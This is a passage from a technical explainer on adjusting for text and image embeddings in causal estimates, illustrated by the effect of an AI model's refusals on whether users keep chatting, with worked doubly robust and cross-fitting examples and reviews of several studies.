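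Estimates that adjust for different embeddings can also agree while all missing the same confounder. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues estimated how demand for clothing and shoes on Amazon responds to price, adjusting for seven combinations of product text, images and attributes. Across the seven, the estimated change in their demand measure for a 1% price rise ranged only from −1.137% to −1.167%. The choice of combination hardly affects the estimate, but all seven could miss the same short-lived promotion. Comparing a rich embedding with a deliberately poorer one can suggest how large the errors might plausibly be, but it can't measure the effect of information that both leave out.

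### What the message lacks and what the encoder drops

The software in the example may have mislabelled 10% of users because their messages gave no sign of their type, or because the encoder (the network that computes the embedding) lost signs that were there. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) make this distinction in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, and it determines what an operator can do about the bias.

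The two kinds of loss add up. Suppose a perfect reader of the messages could identify 95% of each type, and the encoder reduces this to 90%. Adjusting for the perfect reader's label would give an estimated drop of 11.4 points. Of the 11.2 points of bias, 6.4 then come from information missing from the messages and 4.8 from information the encoder loses. A better encoder can remove at most the 4.8 points. Removing the other 6.4 would require more information about the user, or a setting in which the model's refusals depend only on the message.

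How much information an encoder discards depends on how it works. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) analyzes a simple encoder that averages the embeddings of a document's words. It models each document as a mixture of topics, each with its own word frequencies. Under that model, adjusting for the embedding is equivalent to adjusting for the topic mixture, so adjusting for the embedding is enough if the mixture captures all the confounding. The equivalence requires long documents, different embeddings for different mixtures, and at least K − 1 embedding dimensions for K topics.

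An embedding with 1,024 numbers probably has enough dimensions. The shortness of chat messages is a bigger problem, because the noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of words, so a 20-word message is five times as noisy as a 500-word one. Topic may also be the wrong thing to preserve, because "How do I stop my neighbour poisoning my dog?" and "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" have the same topic and nearly the same words, but a model would probably refuse only one of them. Freyaldenhoven's theory doesn't cover modern encoders, which use transformers and take word order into account, so only experiments can show what these encoders preserve.

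Zhong and colleagues ran experiments on real texts with simulated treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect. In one experiment, whether a newsgroup post was about computers influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and the true effect was 2. The unadjusted estimate was off by 0.15. Adjusting for an off-the-shelf embedding increased the error slightly, to 0.19.

The embeddings still contained the topic. When Zhong and colleagues passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an embedding as a set of features of which only a few are active for any one text, the error fell to 0.05. The autoencoder received only the embeddings, not the posts, so the information must have come from them. The earlier error probably arose because the simple regression models could use the information in the autoencoder's features but not in the original embeddings. In a harder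 case, with EU laws that could each belong to several of five subject areas, the same method reduced the error only from 0.29 to 0.13.

Their procedure selects the features that help to predict the treatment, and they also describe a warning sign that the embedding is too small, which is that the procedure selects nearly all of its features. When they allowed only 32 features instead of 128, the procedure selected nearly all 32 in the more complex tests, which suggests that 32 were too few. Unused features do not prove that the embedding is large enough.

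### What image encoders lose

Many image encoders follow the design of CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, and learn from pairs of images and captions. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, so it favors details a caption would mention and does little to preserve others.

A CLIP embedding captures mainly the gist of an image. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports that CLIP relies on the overall name of an object and makes poor use of details such as "fluffy tails" or "blue eyes". *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) reports that CLIP barely registers a person in a picture dominated by a plane, motorcycle or bus.

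An object's position in the image also affects how accurately these models match the image to a description. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models of this family on photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture, with four descriptions to choose from. Every model's accuracy was at least 17 percentage points lower when the object was not near the center of the image. OpenAI's larger CLIP model fell from 94% to 77%, and a smaller open model fell from 66% to 11%, which is worse than guessing.

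Chew and colleagues traced the loss to the last step in one common encoder design. These encoders first compute numbers for each patch of the image, and those numbers still contained information about the off-center object. The information was lost when the encoder pooled them into a single embedding. An analyst could avoid this loss by storing the numbers for every patch, but the representation would be much larger. Drawing red boxes around the objects before encoding raised some models' scores on the off-center images by up to 40 points but lowered others.

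Newer encoders still often miss small details. *Clipstral* (2026), which introduces an image and text encoder from Mistral, tests recognition of small details in full high-resolution photographs. Every model tested scored within 10 points of chance.

Conversation logs contain many images where the response depends on small details. For example, a user might upload a photo of a pill bottle and ask how many are safe to take. An embedding may record the pill bottle but lose the drug's name, which determined whether the model answered or refused. The experiments above don't measure how much text in a screenshot survives, or whether an embedding can tell one person from another. Both kinds of detail are probably at risk of being lost, since a caption like "screenshot of a group chat" quotes none of the messages and captions seldom name private individuals. Transcribing any text in the image and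 embedding it separately would be a sensible precaution.

Some lost details are harmless because the deployed model never had them either. Many models that accept images compute visual features with one network and project them into a form that a language model can use. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) studies the visual information lost in this projection. If the drug's name was lost there, it couldn't have affected the model's decision to refuse, and an analyst who adjusts for everything the model did use doesn't need it. This doesn't hold if a separate image filter made the decision, because the filter may have detected the name even though the language model didn't.

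### The deployed model's own representation

For refusals, the best control may therefore be the deployed model's internal representation of the conversation. A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and uses them to compute the probabilities of its next word. The input can affect the chance of a refusal only through these numbers. They determine the propensity score, together with the sampling settings. Christgau and Hansen's result then implies that adjusting for these numbers is as good as adjusting for the full input.

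The complete set of numbers is very large, and a smaller summary may not have the same guarantee. For example, the last list of numbers before the response determines the probabilities of only the first word. That list may be nearly enough when a refusal is recognizable from its opening words, but it is less adequate when the model begins politely and declines three sentences later.

An analyst also needs access to the model, because logs don't normally store its internal representations. Someone has to rerun the same version on the same input, including any system prompt and memory. Outside researchers can't do this for GPT-4 because OpenAI has not released its internals. If they use a similar open model instead, its representations reflect what leads that model to refuse, which may differ from what leads GPT-4 to refuse. An operator that can rerun the model could also do without the representation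 by running the same input many times and counting the refusals.

The guarantee covers only decisions the model itself made. When staff ban a user or a user chooses which model to use, the model's internal representations are just another embedding of the text.

An operator can combine two embeddings. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that if an analyst joins them, the bias is at most the first one's typical error in the outcome regression times the second one's typical error in the balancing weight. A general text encoder that captures something about the user could therefore supplement the model's internal numbers, and each would limit the bias from what the other leaves out.

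## Computing the adjustment from an embedding

After choosing an embedding Z, the analyst fits two functions of it: the propensity score, m(Z), and the outcome regression, written g(1, Z) for a refusal and g(0, Z) for an answer. In the thousand conversations, either function was enough to give the right effect because both were exact. Functions fitted to a log are never exact, so analysts usually combine the two in a doubly robust estimator, which approaches the right effect as the log grows if either function approaches its true value.

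### The contribution of one conversation

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, give the formulas for both kinds of average. Let T be 1 after a refusal and 0 after an answer, and let Y be 1 if the user continues. For the average effect, each conversation contributes

g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + T × (Y − g(1, Z)) / m(Z) − (1 − T) × (Y − g(0, Z)) / (1 − m(Z)),

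and the estimate is the mean of these contributions.

The difference g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) is the effect that the outcome regression predicts for this message. The term with T corrects that prediction using refused conversations. It divides the prediction error by the chance of a refusal, so that each refused conversation also represents similar ones that the model answered. The term with 1 − T makes the same correction using answered conversations. Schulte and colleagues mistakenly print the last term with a plus sign, which would double the regression's error instead of removing it.

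For the 500 one-off requesters, m is 0.8, g(1, Z) is 0.25 and g(0, Z) is 0.30. A refused user who leaves contributes −0.05 − 0.25/0.8 = −0.3625. The other cases work the same way:

| One-off requesters | Conversations | Contribution of each |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, continued | 100 | 0.8875 |
| Refused, left | 300 | −0.3625 |
| Answered, continued | 30 | −3.55 |
| Answered, left | 70 | 1.45 |

None of these numbers is a plausible effect for one person, but their average is −0.05, the correct 5-point loss.

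The contributions have a standard deviation of about 1.16 across all 1,000 conversations. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 3.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a 12-point loss to a 2-point gain. Even with perfect functions, 1,000 conversations are too few to distinguish this effect from zero. With 100,000, the interval would extend about 0.7 points either side of the estimate.

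To see the double robustness, suppose the outcome regression ignores the type of user and predicts 45% after every refusal and 50% after every answer. With the correct propensity score, the estimate is still the correct 5-point loss. The estimate is also correct if the outcome regression is correct and the propensity score is 0.5 for everyone. If both functions ignore the type of user, the estimate is a 29-point loss, the same as the raw gap.

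For the effect on the treated, each conversation contributes

T × (Y − g(0, Z)) − (1 − T) × (Y − g(0, Z)) × m(Z) / (1 − m(Z)),

and the analyst divides the mean by the share of conversations that the model refused. This formula doesn't need g(1, Z), because the log already shows what refused users did. The part with T compares their behavior with the prediction for an answer. The rest corrects that prediction using answered conversations, weighted to resemble the refused ones. An answered one-off requester gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and an answered casual user a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

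### Cross-fitting and the product of errors

Errors in the two fitted functions multiply, much like the errors from an imperfect embedding in the previous section. In the example, ignoring user type in both functions adds 24 points of bias. If the predictions and the weights are each halfway between the values that ignore user type and the correct ones, the bias is 6 points, a quarter as large.

This product has to shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of conversations, because the random error of an average and the width of its confidence interval shrink at that rate. If the bias shrinks more slowly, a larger log produces a narrower interval around a wrong number. With 10,000 conversations, 1/√n is 0.01, and two errors of 0.1 each already have a product of that size. The product shrinks fast enough if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and one can shrink more slowly if the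 other shrinks faster. If the operator knows the propensity score exactly, the outcome regression only has to converge to the truth, at any rate.

Overfitting can undermine all this. A linear regression on 1,024 numbers can match the outcomes of 1,000 conversations exactly. Its prediction errors are then all zero, so the correction terms vanish and the estimate depends entirely on a regression that has memorized the data. Cross-fitting avoids this by never evaluating a function on conversations that helped to fit it:

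1. Split the log at random into equal parts, for example five.
2. Set one part aside and fit m and g on the other four.
3. Use these functions to compute the contributions of the conversations in the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each part and average the results.

*Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016), the longer paper behind these formulas, explains why both the doubly robust formula and cross-fitting are necessary. Machine-learning methods shrink their predictions, which biases the estimate. The doubly robust formula reduces this bias, and cross-fitting removes the bias from overfitting.

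The estimate still depends somewhat on the random split. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure many times (they use 100), reporting the mean or median estimate, and adding the variation between splits to the standard error. In their Amazon study, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also kept all records of the same product in the same part of the split. For a deployment log, the equivalent is to keep each user's conversations together. Otherwise, a flexible function fitted on some of a user's conversations might predict outcomes in the others from details specific to that user.

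### Why the axes of an embedding are arbitrary

How fast the errors shrink depends on the learner, the method that fits m and g. With 1,024 inputs, every learner must assume something about the shape of these functions. Schulte and colleagues' main technical result is that some common assumptions make little sense for embeddings, because an embedding's axes are arbitrary.

After computing the embedding Z, the network multiplies it by a weight matrix A in the next layer. If we replaced Z with QZ and A with AQ⁻¹, where Q is an invertible linear map such as a rotation, the outputs would be the same, because AQ⁻¹QZ = AZ. Training depends only on the outputs, so it doesn't tie any coordinate of Z to a particular property of the text.

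Changing the axes generally destroys sparsity, the assumption that only a few coordinates matter. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates and the chance of a refusal depends only on z₁, which measures bluntness. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Bluntness is now (u − v)/√2, so both coordinates matter. The rotation can also destroy additivity, the assumption that each coordinate makes a separate contribution. If the chance of a refusal depends on z₁², then in the new coordinates it depends on (u² − 2uv + v²)/2, which includes the product uv. Schulte and colleagues prove that almost every invertible linear map destroys both properties, except in trivial cases.

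The linear map preserves smoothness because it adds no kinks or jumps. It also preserves intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the embeddings actually vary, just as a sheet of paper stays two-dimensional however you turn it.

These results affect the choice of learner. The lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, relies on sparsity, which a rotation can destroy. Decision trees split on one coordinate at a time and need many splits to approximate a slanted boundary, and random forests and boosted trees have the same weakness. Ordinary linear regression makes the same predictions whatever the axes, and the first layer of a neural network can undo a rotation. Shimizu (2026), in *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data*, also advises against the lasso and recommends shallow neural networks or ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients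 without setting them to zero. Ridge regression is unaffected by rotation but depends on how much the map stretches each axis, so Shimizu's guarantee for it assumes a limit on the stretching.

### When the confidence interval is valid

Low intrinsic dimension helps because the error of a general-purpose learner shrinks like n^(−s/(2s + d)), where s is the number of derivatives the function has and d is the number of inputs. With s = 2 and d = 1,024, a log a million times larger would reduce the error by less than 3%. If the learner adapts to an intrinsic dimension of 12, its error shrinks like n^(−1/8), which is much faster but still slower than n^(−1/4). At that dimension, the function would need more than six derivatives for the error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

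Schulte and colleagues therefore also assume that m and g are built up in steps from simpler functions, each smooth and with few inputs. For each of these functions, they divide the number of derivatives by the number of inputs. They include the step that maps the embedding to the first set of simpler functions, using the intrinsic dimension as its number of inputs. If the smallest ratio for g times the smallest ratio for m exceeds 1/4, suitable neural networks can make the product of errors shrink fast enough. This holds, for example, if every function has more than half as many derivatives as inputs.

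Under this condition, the cross-fitted confidence interval is valid if the embedding is valid, the propensity score stays a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and the outcome meets mild technical conditions. The smoothness condition is hard to check because it concerns the true functions, which the analyst doesn't know.

Shimizu points out that this result ignores errors from the encoder's own training. An encoder learns from a finite sample and for a different task, such as predicting missing words, and its mistakes carry over into m and g. These mistakes matter more when the original task has little in common with the new one. In the simplest linear case, preserving every direction of the embedding takes at least as many training tasks as the embedding has numbers. Word prediction easily meets this requirement in the larger version of BERT, which has about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words)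 to predict and 1,024 numbers in its embedding. ResNet50, a common image network, learns 1,000 categories but has 2,048 numbers in its embedding, so its training can't cover every direction that might affect a refusal.

### Film reviews and chest X-rays

Schulte and colleagues tested the learners on real texts and images with simulated treatments and outcomes. The texts were from a collection of 50,000 film reviews. BERT converted the first 128 tokens of each review into 768 numbers, and the two main experiments used samples of 1,000 and 4,000 reviews. The images were from a set of 5,863 chest X-rays of children, of which the team kept 3,769, one per patient. A network trained on other chest X-rays converted each image into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and these vectors had an intrinsic dimension of about 12.

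In the simplest experiment, the only confounder was a label for whether the review was positive or, for X-rays, whether the child had pneumonia. Positive reviews and pneumonia cases had a 70% chance of treatment, and the others had a 30% chance. The label also lowered the outcome, so directly comparing treated and untreated cases underestimated the true effect, which was 2. In a harder experiment, the confounding came from five numbers that another network had extracted from the embedding. In a third, it came from the product of all 1,024 numbers in the X-ray embedding.

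| Source of confounding | Learners that removed most of the bias | Learners that stayed biased |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Linear models | Lasso, random forest |
| Five numbers extracted from the embedding | Neural network | Random forest |
| Product of all 1,024 numbers | None | Neural network, random forest |

The table covers estimates that used both the propensity score and the outcome regression. The experiments used a simpler version of the estimating score that assumes the same effect for everyone, which was true in the simulations. With the outcome regression alone, all three learners stayed biased in the label experiment. In the five-number experiment, the outcome regression alone had little bias when fitted with a neural network, but its confidence intervals were too narrow.

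These results are consistent with the argument about rotation but don't rule out other explanations. Each comparison had only five runs, and a random forest may need more than a few thousand examples. In the five-number experiment, the team computed the confounder from the embedding, so the embedding was guaranteed to contain it. The experiment therefore tests whether a learner can use the information in an embedding, but an embedding of a deployment log may not contain the needed information.

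The same team compared pre-trained embeddings with image networks trained from scratch. With 500 X-rays and confounding by the label, linear models on the pre-trained embeddings gave unbiased estimates and reliable intervals, whereas estimates from a five-layer network trained from scratch had a strong negative bias. Networks trained from scratch also did badly with a simpler design and with all 3,769 images. An operator with millions of images might get better results by training a network from scratch, but these experiments are too small to test that.

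### Simulated freelancers

*Reading Between the Lines* reports a similar advantage for neural networks over trees, but all its data, including the text, are simulated. The study simulated 2,000 freelancers with hidden levels of ability and motivation, both of which affected who completed a training course. It used templates to generate each freelancer's profile based on their ability. Ordinary variables such as education and experience explained 45% of the variation in ability, while embeddings of the profiles explained 85%.

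The true effect of the course was an extra $557 a month:

| Method | Estimated effect | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | $1,156 | +108% |
| Ordinary variables only | $866 | +55% |
| With text, boosted trees | $690 | +24% |
| With text, standard neural network | $615 | +10% |

The study highlights a smaller network with an error of −0.86%, but this network was chosen from several by comparing their estimates with the true effect, which nobody analyzing a real log could do. Across ten random starts, the standard network's average error was 8%, compared with 23% and 17% for two kinds of boosted trees, although the network's estimates varied more.

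The study attributes the gap to trees splitting on one coordinate at a time. This explanation is less convincing here than for the film reviews, because the study first converted the embeddings to principal components, which are axes ordered by how much the data vary along them. The first component had a −0.85 correlation with ability, so the trees had a useful axis to split on. The errors could also have come partly from the estimator, which assumes the same effect for everyone although the simulated effect varied with ability, and from the profiles, which reflected motivation only through its modest correlation with ability.

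Neither set of experiments supports using a neural network by default. Linear models worked well with the film reviews, although simple regressions failed in the newsgroup test described earlier. An analyst can sensibly try linear, ridge and neural-network learners and compare how well each predicts both the treatment and the outcome on held-out data. Comparing the effect estimates instead would tempt the analyst to pick the one they expected.

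### Tuning the encoder on the same log

So far, the encoder has been fixed before the analysis, but an analyst may want to fine-tune it on the log, as Veitch and colleagues did with BERT. Tuning on the whole log defeats cross-fitting because the encoder learns from the held-out conversations. Tuning separately within each split avoids this but gives each split its own embedding. Different embeddings can lead to different adjusted effects even with unlimited data, so the usual confidence interval no longer has a single fixed target.

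Aradillas Fernández and colleagues propose three remedies. One is fixed-menu fine-tuning, in which the analyst fixes the whole procedure in advance, including which encoders it may use. Within each split, the analyst fine-tunes one encoder to predict the outcome and can fine-tune another to estimate the balancing weight. This method uses the entire log and has one fixed target, but the fitted functions must approach the best ones that the whole menu could produce, at the product rate described above. If the procedure ends by picking one encoder from the menu, the fitted functions may never approach that best.

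Joint-loss tuning trains one encoder for both purposes by minimizing a combined measure of the two errors. The confidence interval then covers the average of the effects defined by the different splits' embeddings. This approach also uses the whole log and requires only that the fitted contributions converge, however slowly, as the log grows. An analyst can check for problems by comparing the fitted functions across splits.

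Double representation selection sets aside part of the log for tuning. The analyst uses that part to choose, by any method, one embedding for the outcome and one for the balancing weight, then joins them and freezes the result before analyzing the rest of the log. Setting aside a fifth of the log raises the standard error by about 12% because the remaining sample is smaller, which is a small increase for an operator with millions of conversations.

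In the Amazon data, tuning hardly changed the estimated response to a 1% price rise. It was −1.142% with fixed encoders, −1.129% with either fixed-menu fine-tuning or joint-loss tuning, and −1.146% with double representation selection, with standard errors of about 0.02 points. The tuned encoders predicted demand only slightly better. Shimizu recommends checking on held-out data whether tuning improves the predictions, since it sometimes makes them worse.

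## Richer embeddings leave fewer comparable cases

An embedding that preserves more of a message is more likely to contain the confounders, but it also predicts the treatment better. If it predicts refusals almost perfectly, few refused conversations have a similar answered conversation to compare them with. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adding variables usually makes it more plausible that no confounder remains and less plausible that overlap holds.

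### When one conversation stands for fifty

If the model answers a message it had a 98% chance of refusing, that conversation gets a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, so it represents itself and 49 similar conversations that the model refused.

Suppose the model refuses 2% of casual users and 98% of one-off requesters in the thousand conversations, and the log records each user's type correctly. The model then refuses 10 casual users, each with a weight of 50, and 490 one-off requesters, each with a weight of about 1.02. If one of those 10 casual users writes again instead of leaving, the estimate moves by 50/1,000, or 5 points, which is as large as the true effect. The effective sample size, a common summary of this problem, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 500 refused conversations, it is 320 in the original example and 39 here. The standard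 error rises from 3.7 to 10.6 points, so the operator would need about eight times as many conversations for the same precision.

Analysts often clip extreme propensity scores, for example by replacing anything above 0.97 with 0.97. Clipping limits the largest weight to about 33 but introduces bias if the extreme scores were correct.

### What overlap requires of a long list of numbers

Strict overlap requires every propensity score to lie between some number η and 1 − η. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that, under this condition, no classifier can predict the treatment with an accuracy above 1 − η. If a program predicts refusals from the embedding and is right 97% of the time on a large held-out sample, strict overlap with η = 5% has failed.

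Strict overlap also limits how much the two groups can differ on average. Suppose the model refuses half of all conversations and η is 5%. If the embedding consists of 10 unrelated numbers, their means can differ between refused and answered conversations by at most 1.3 standard deviations on average. With 1,024 unrelated numbers, the limit is 0.13. The numbers in a real embedding are related, which loosens the limit. If they varied equally along only 12 directions, the limit would be 1.2 standard deviations, which rules out very little. The length of the embedding therefore matters less than how much it reveals about the treatment.

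An operator can limit the possible share of comparable conversations using the error rate of a classifier that predicts refusals. Suppose the best possible classifier is wrong about 2% of conversations. Where the chance of a refusal is between 10% and 90%, it must be wrong at least 10% of the time, so such conversations can make up at most 2/10, or 20%, of the log. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) apply the same bound to text embeddings in *The Confounder Trap*. They point out that any classifier's held-out error will do, because the best possible classifier's error can't be higher.

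Discarding information has the opposite effect. Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, prove that a coarser representation never makes overlap worse. For each kind of conversation, they take its share among the treated, divide it by its share among the untreated, and average the square of this ratio over the untreated. A result of 1 means that the groups look identical. In the original thousand conversations, the result depends on what the analyst adjusts for:

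| Adjusting for | Overlap measure (1 is best) | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| True type of user | 3.25 | None |
| Label that is right 90% of the time | 2.20 | 11.2 points |
| Nothing | 1 | 24 points |

Good overlap is therefore no evidence of a good adjustment, because the easiest way to get it is to throw away the confounder.

The deployed model's internal representation is useful as a control because it contains the propensity score for the model's refusals, but for the same reason it leaves the poorest overlap. Clivio and colleagues analyzed a simplified setting with normally distributed variables and linear representations. They found that, among representations that cause no bias, those that preserve the propensity score had the worst overlap and those that preserve the outcome regression had the best.

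### True and apparent lack of overlap

If a filter blocks every request for instructions to make a nerve agent, the log contains no evidence of what these users would do after an answer. This is a true lack of overlap, and neither a larger log nor a different embedding would fix it. D'Amour and colleagues note that an estimate from other conversations would apply here if the effect were the same for everyone, but this extrapolation can't be checked with the log. Without it, we can only estimate a range. If 30% of the blocked users write again, the block could have done anything from lowering that share by 70 percentage points to raising it by 30. A model that refuses one kind of request almost every time leaves nearly the same gap, and Kireyev could not analyze the logs of one model that refused heavily.

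Suppose a filter blocks every message containing the word "kill". The word is used by 20% of casual users, perhaps in questions about computer processes, and by 80% of one-off requesters. Suppose also that among users of the same type, using the word is unrelated to whether they write again, except through the refusal it triggers. If the embedding preserves the word, every conversation has a refusal chance of 0% or 100%, so no refused conversation has a comparable one that wasn't refused. If the embedding preserves only the type of user, the chances are 20% and 80%, and the estimate is the correct 5-point effect. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, call this kind of failure an apparent overlap violation.

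The log can't show whether a lack of overlap is true or apparent. The filter blocked everyone who used the word, so there is no record of whether they would have behaved like other users of their type if they had received an answer. The analyst has to judge whether whatever triggered the filter also affects the outcome. A stray word probably doesn't, but a request for a nerve agent probably does.

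Overlap can also seem to fail because of overfitting. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulated a treatment that depended on one hidden confounder with good overlap. They fitted the propensity model only to a large number of proxies for that confounder, most of them zero in any one case. Many of the estimated propensity scores were close to 0 or 1, and the share below 0.03 or above 0.97 grew with the number of proxies. These extreme scores must have been estimation errors. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the proxies add no information about the treatment beyond the hidden factor, the true propensity score given the proxies stays within the same limits as the score given the hidden factor. More data, stronger shrinkage or fewer inputs can reduce these errors.

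### Keeping only what predicts the outcome

An embedding has to preserve only the outcome regression or the balancing weights, as Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show, so an analyst can discard details that predict only the treatment. Gui and Veitch do this in four steps:

1. Train a language model to predict the outcome from the text, once with the treatment and once without it.
2. Discard everything except these two predictions.
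3. Estimate the propensity score from the two predictions.
4. Use the results in the doubly robust formula for the effect on the treated.

With only two inputs, even a simple learner can estimate the propensity score well. The confidence interval is then valid if the outcome regression's error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) and some technical conditions hold.

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music. The treatment was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars, and the simulated outcome depended partly on whether the product was a CD. They compared their method with simply averaging the difference between the two predictions. Their method had the smaller error in seven of eight settings. When the true effect was 1, confounding was strong and outcomes were noisy, its error was 0.05, compared with 0.55 for the simpler method. Its 95% intervals contained the true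 effect in only 57% to 87% of runs, but the simpler method's intervals did so in at most 2%.

In these tests, the treatment is a property of the text, so the text always reveals it. A refusal is the system's response to the text, but the method could still help if the message nearly determines that response. Its main weakness is that it relies heavily on the outcome predictions. If they miss a confounder, the propensity score computed from them misses it too, so the analyst loses the usual benefit of combining two separate models. An operator who can measure the chance of a refusal by rerunning the system would be giving up the more reliable of those two models.

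When the analyst knows which words define the treatment, Neubrander and colleagues propose removing those words before training the representation. In the filter example, this would mean deleting "kill" from every message. They advise against erasing everything in an embedding that predicts the treatment, because confounders predict it too.

### Selecting the words that carry confounding

Zhang and Cai's method learns which words to keep by giving each word a weight between 0 and 1, predicting the treatment and the outcome from the weighted text, and penalizing weights that are not close to 0 or 1. It also penalizes any relationship between the treatment and outcome prediction errors. If the chosen words are sufficient, these errors should be unrelated. A relationship shows that something is missing, but finding none doesn't prove that the words are sufficient. This reasoning also requires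 random variation in the outcome that is independent of the treatment and text, which fits a continuous outcome better than a yes-or-no record of whether a user wrote again.

The tests used hospital notes about patients with sepsis. When the simulated confounding came from a few keywords, such as "shock" and "infection", the two penalties reduced the share of propensity scores below 0.03 or above 0.97 from 30% to 11%. The average error of the doubly robust estimate fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

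Further tests varied where in the note the confounding information was:

| Location of the confounding information | Weighting: error with selection | Weighting: error without | Doubly robust: error with selection | Doubly robust: error without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 words | 0.172 | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.278 |
| One short passage | 0.276 | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.424 |
| The whole note | 0.288 | 0.134 | 0.388 | 0.371 |

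Selecting words increased the effective sample size in all three cases, including the last, where it made the estimates worse. In a chat message, a user's purpose may be clear from a few words, such as "for my chemistry class". Persistence or skill is more likely to show in the style of the whole message, and selecting words could discard that information.

Zhang and Cai also estimated the effect of intravenous fluids on readmission to intensive care. With their method, the share of extreme propensity scores fell from 24% to zero, and the doubly robust estimate changed from −0.23 to −0.03. Since nobody knows the true effect, they treat this as evidence of stability rather than accuracy. Discarding a confounder could have produced the same improvement in overlap.

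### Sparse features and matching

Zhong and colleagues used their sparse autoencoder to convert each embedding into 128 features, with at most 32 active for any text. They then applied either a doubly robust estimator with linear models or a matching method. Matching rates each feature in a text as inactive, weak or strong, and compares a treated text only with untreated texts that have the same rating on every feature. An optional step first selects a small set of features that predicts the treatment about as well as all 128.

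The tests used 18,331 newsgroup posts and 62,007 EU laws, with 100 simulations for each setting and a true effect of 2. In the "computer" test, posts about computers had a higher outcome and an 88% chance of treatment, compared with a 50% chance for other posts. The table shows the bias in each setting and, in parentheses, the share of treated texts that the matching kept.

| Confounder | Unadjusted | Embedding, doubly robust | Sparse features, doubly robust | All sparse features, matching | Selected features, matching |
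|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.048 | 0.036 (0.29%) | 0.031 (15%) |
| Religion | 0.087 | 0.120 | 0.029 | 0.006 (0.40%) | 0.039 (82%) |
| Computer, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.191 | 0.054 | 0.021 (0.30%) | 0.027 (4.8%) |
| Several EU subjects | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.132 | 0.034 (0.25%) | 0.031 (0.42%) |

In every setting, adjusting for the ordinary embedding was worse than not adjusting. Matching on all the sparse features worked much better, but in the computer test it kept at most a few dozen treated posts. The 95% intervals from this matching contained the true effect in 91% to 95% of runs. Selecting features kept far more of the newsgroup posts, but the intervals contained the true effect in only 65% to 77% of runs. The doubly robust intervals were so narrow that none contained the true effect.

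For EU laws, matching had a low bias but kept less than 1% of treated laws even after feature selection, and the doubly robust estimate remained far off. An older method that matches on topics instead of sparse features had a similarly low bias, 0.034, and kept 21% of treated laws. It had done worse on the newsgroup posts, but that comparison depended on where the analysts drew the line between weak and strong. Moving the line reduced the older method's bias in the computer test from 0.115 to 0.041 and hardly changed the result for sparse features.

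### Why the film reviews gave a different answer

These results seem to contradict those of Schulte and colleagues, who removed most of the bias in their film-review experiment with linear models on an ordinary embedding. Both teams used a doubly robust estimator, a confounder based on a label and a true effect of 2, but much else differed:

| | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts (computer test) |
|---|---|---|
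| Encoder | BERT, first 128 tokens | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
| Sample | At most 4,000 | 18,331 |
| Confounder | Positive or negative review | About computers or not |
| Chance of treatment | 70% or 30% | 88% or 50% |
| Models | Linear, without the lasso penalty | Linear for the outcome; logistic with shrinkage for the treatment |
| Target | One effect shared by everyone | Effect on the treated |
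| Simulations | 5 | 100 |

Zhong and colleagues suspect that better-chosen and better-tuned models might close much of the gap, but they didn't try other models on the embedding. Their additional tests varied the number of sparse features, how many could be active, and the matching levels. Schulte and colleagues did compare different models on the same embedding. But neither team tried the other's encoder and models on its own texts, so we can't tell from their experiments which difference matters.

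In the newsgroup simulations, a few extreme weights are a less likely explanation, because they would have made the estimates erratic, and the embedding-based estimates were wrong by almost the same amount in all 100 runs. The chance of treatment never exceeded 88%, which rules out a true lack of overlap. Shrinkage in the treatment model could have contributed, especially if the embedding's values were small, because a fixed penalty is then more severe. But a doubly robust estimator should tolerate a poor treatment model if the outcome model is right, so the outcome model probably failed too. With the EU laws, Zhong and colleagues found that the outcome model had not converged, and they suggest that some combinations of subjects had too few treated or untreated laws.

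Either result may not hold for an operator's own log. The operator could check by running the same comparison on its own messages, with a simulated treatment that depends on a known label.

### Which question the remaining conversations answer

Trimming is a simpler remedy, in which the analyst drops conversations with extreme propensity scores. This changes the question unless the effect is the same for everyone, as D'Amour and colleagues point out. Consider another invented log:

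| Kind of request | Conversations | Chance of refusal | Effect of a refusal on continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless | 400 | 1% | −15 points |
| Borderline | 200 | 50% | −5 points |
| Plainly harmful | 400 | 99% | 0 |

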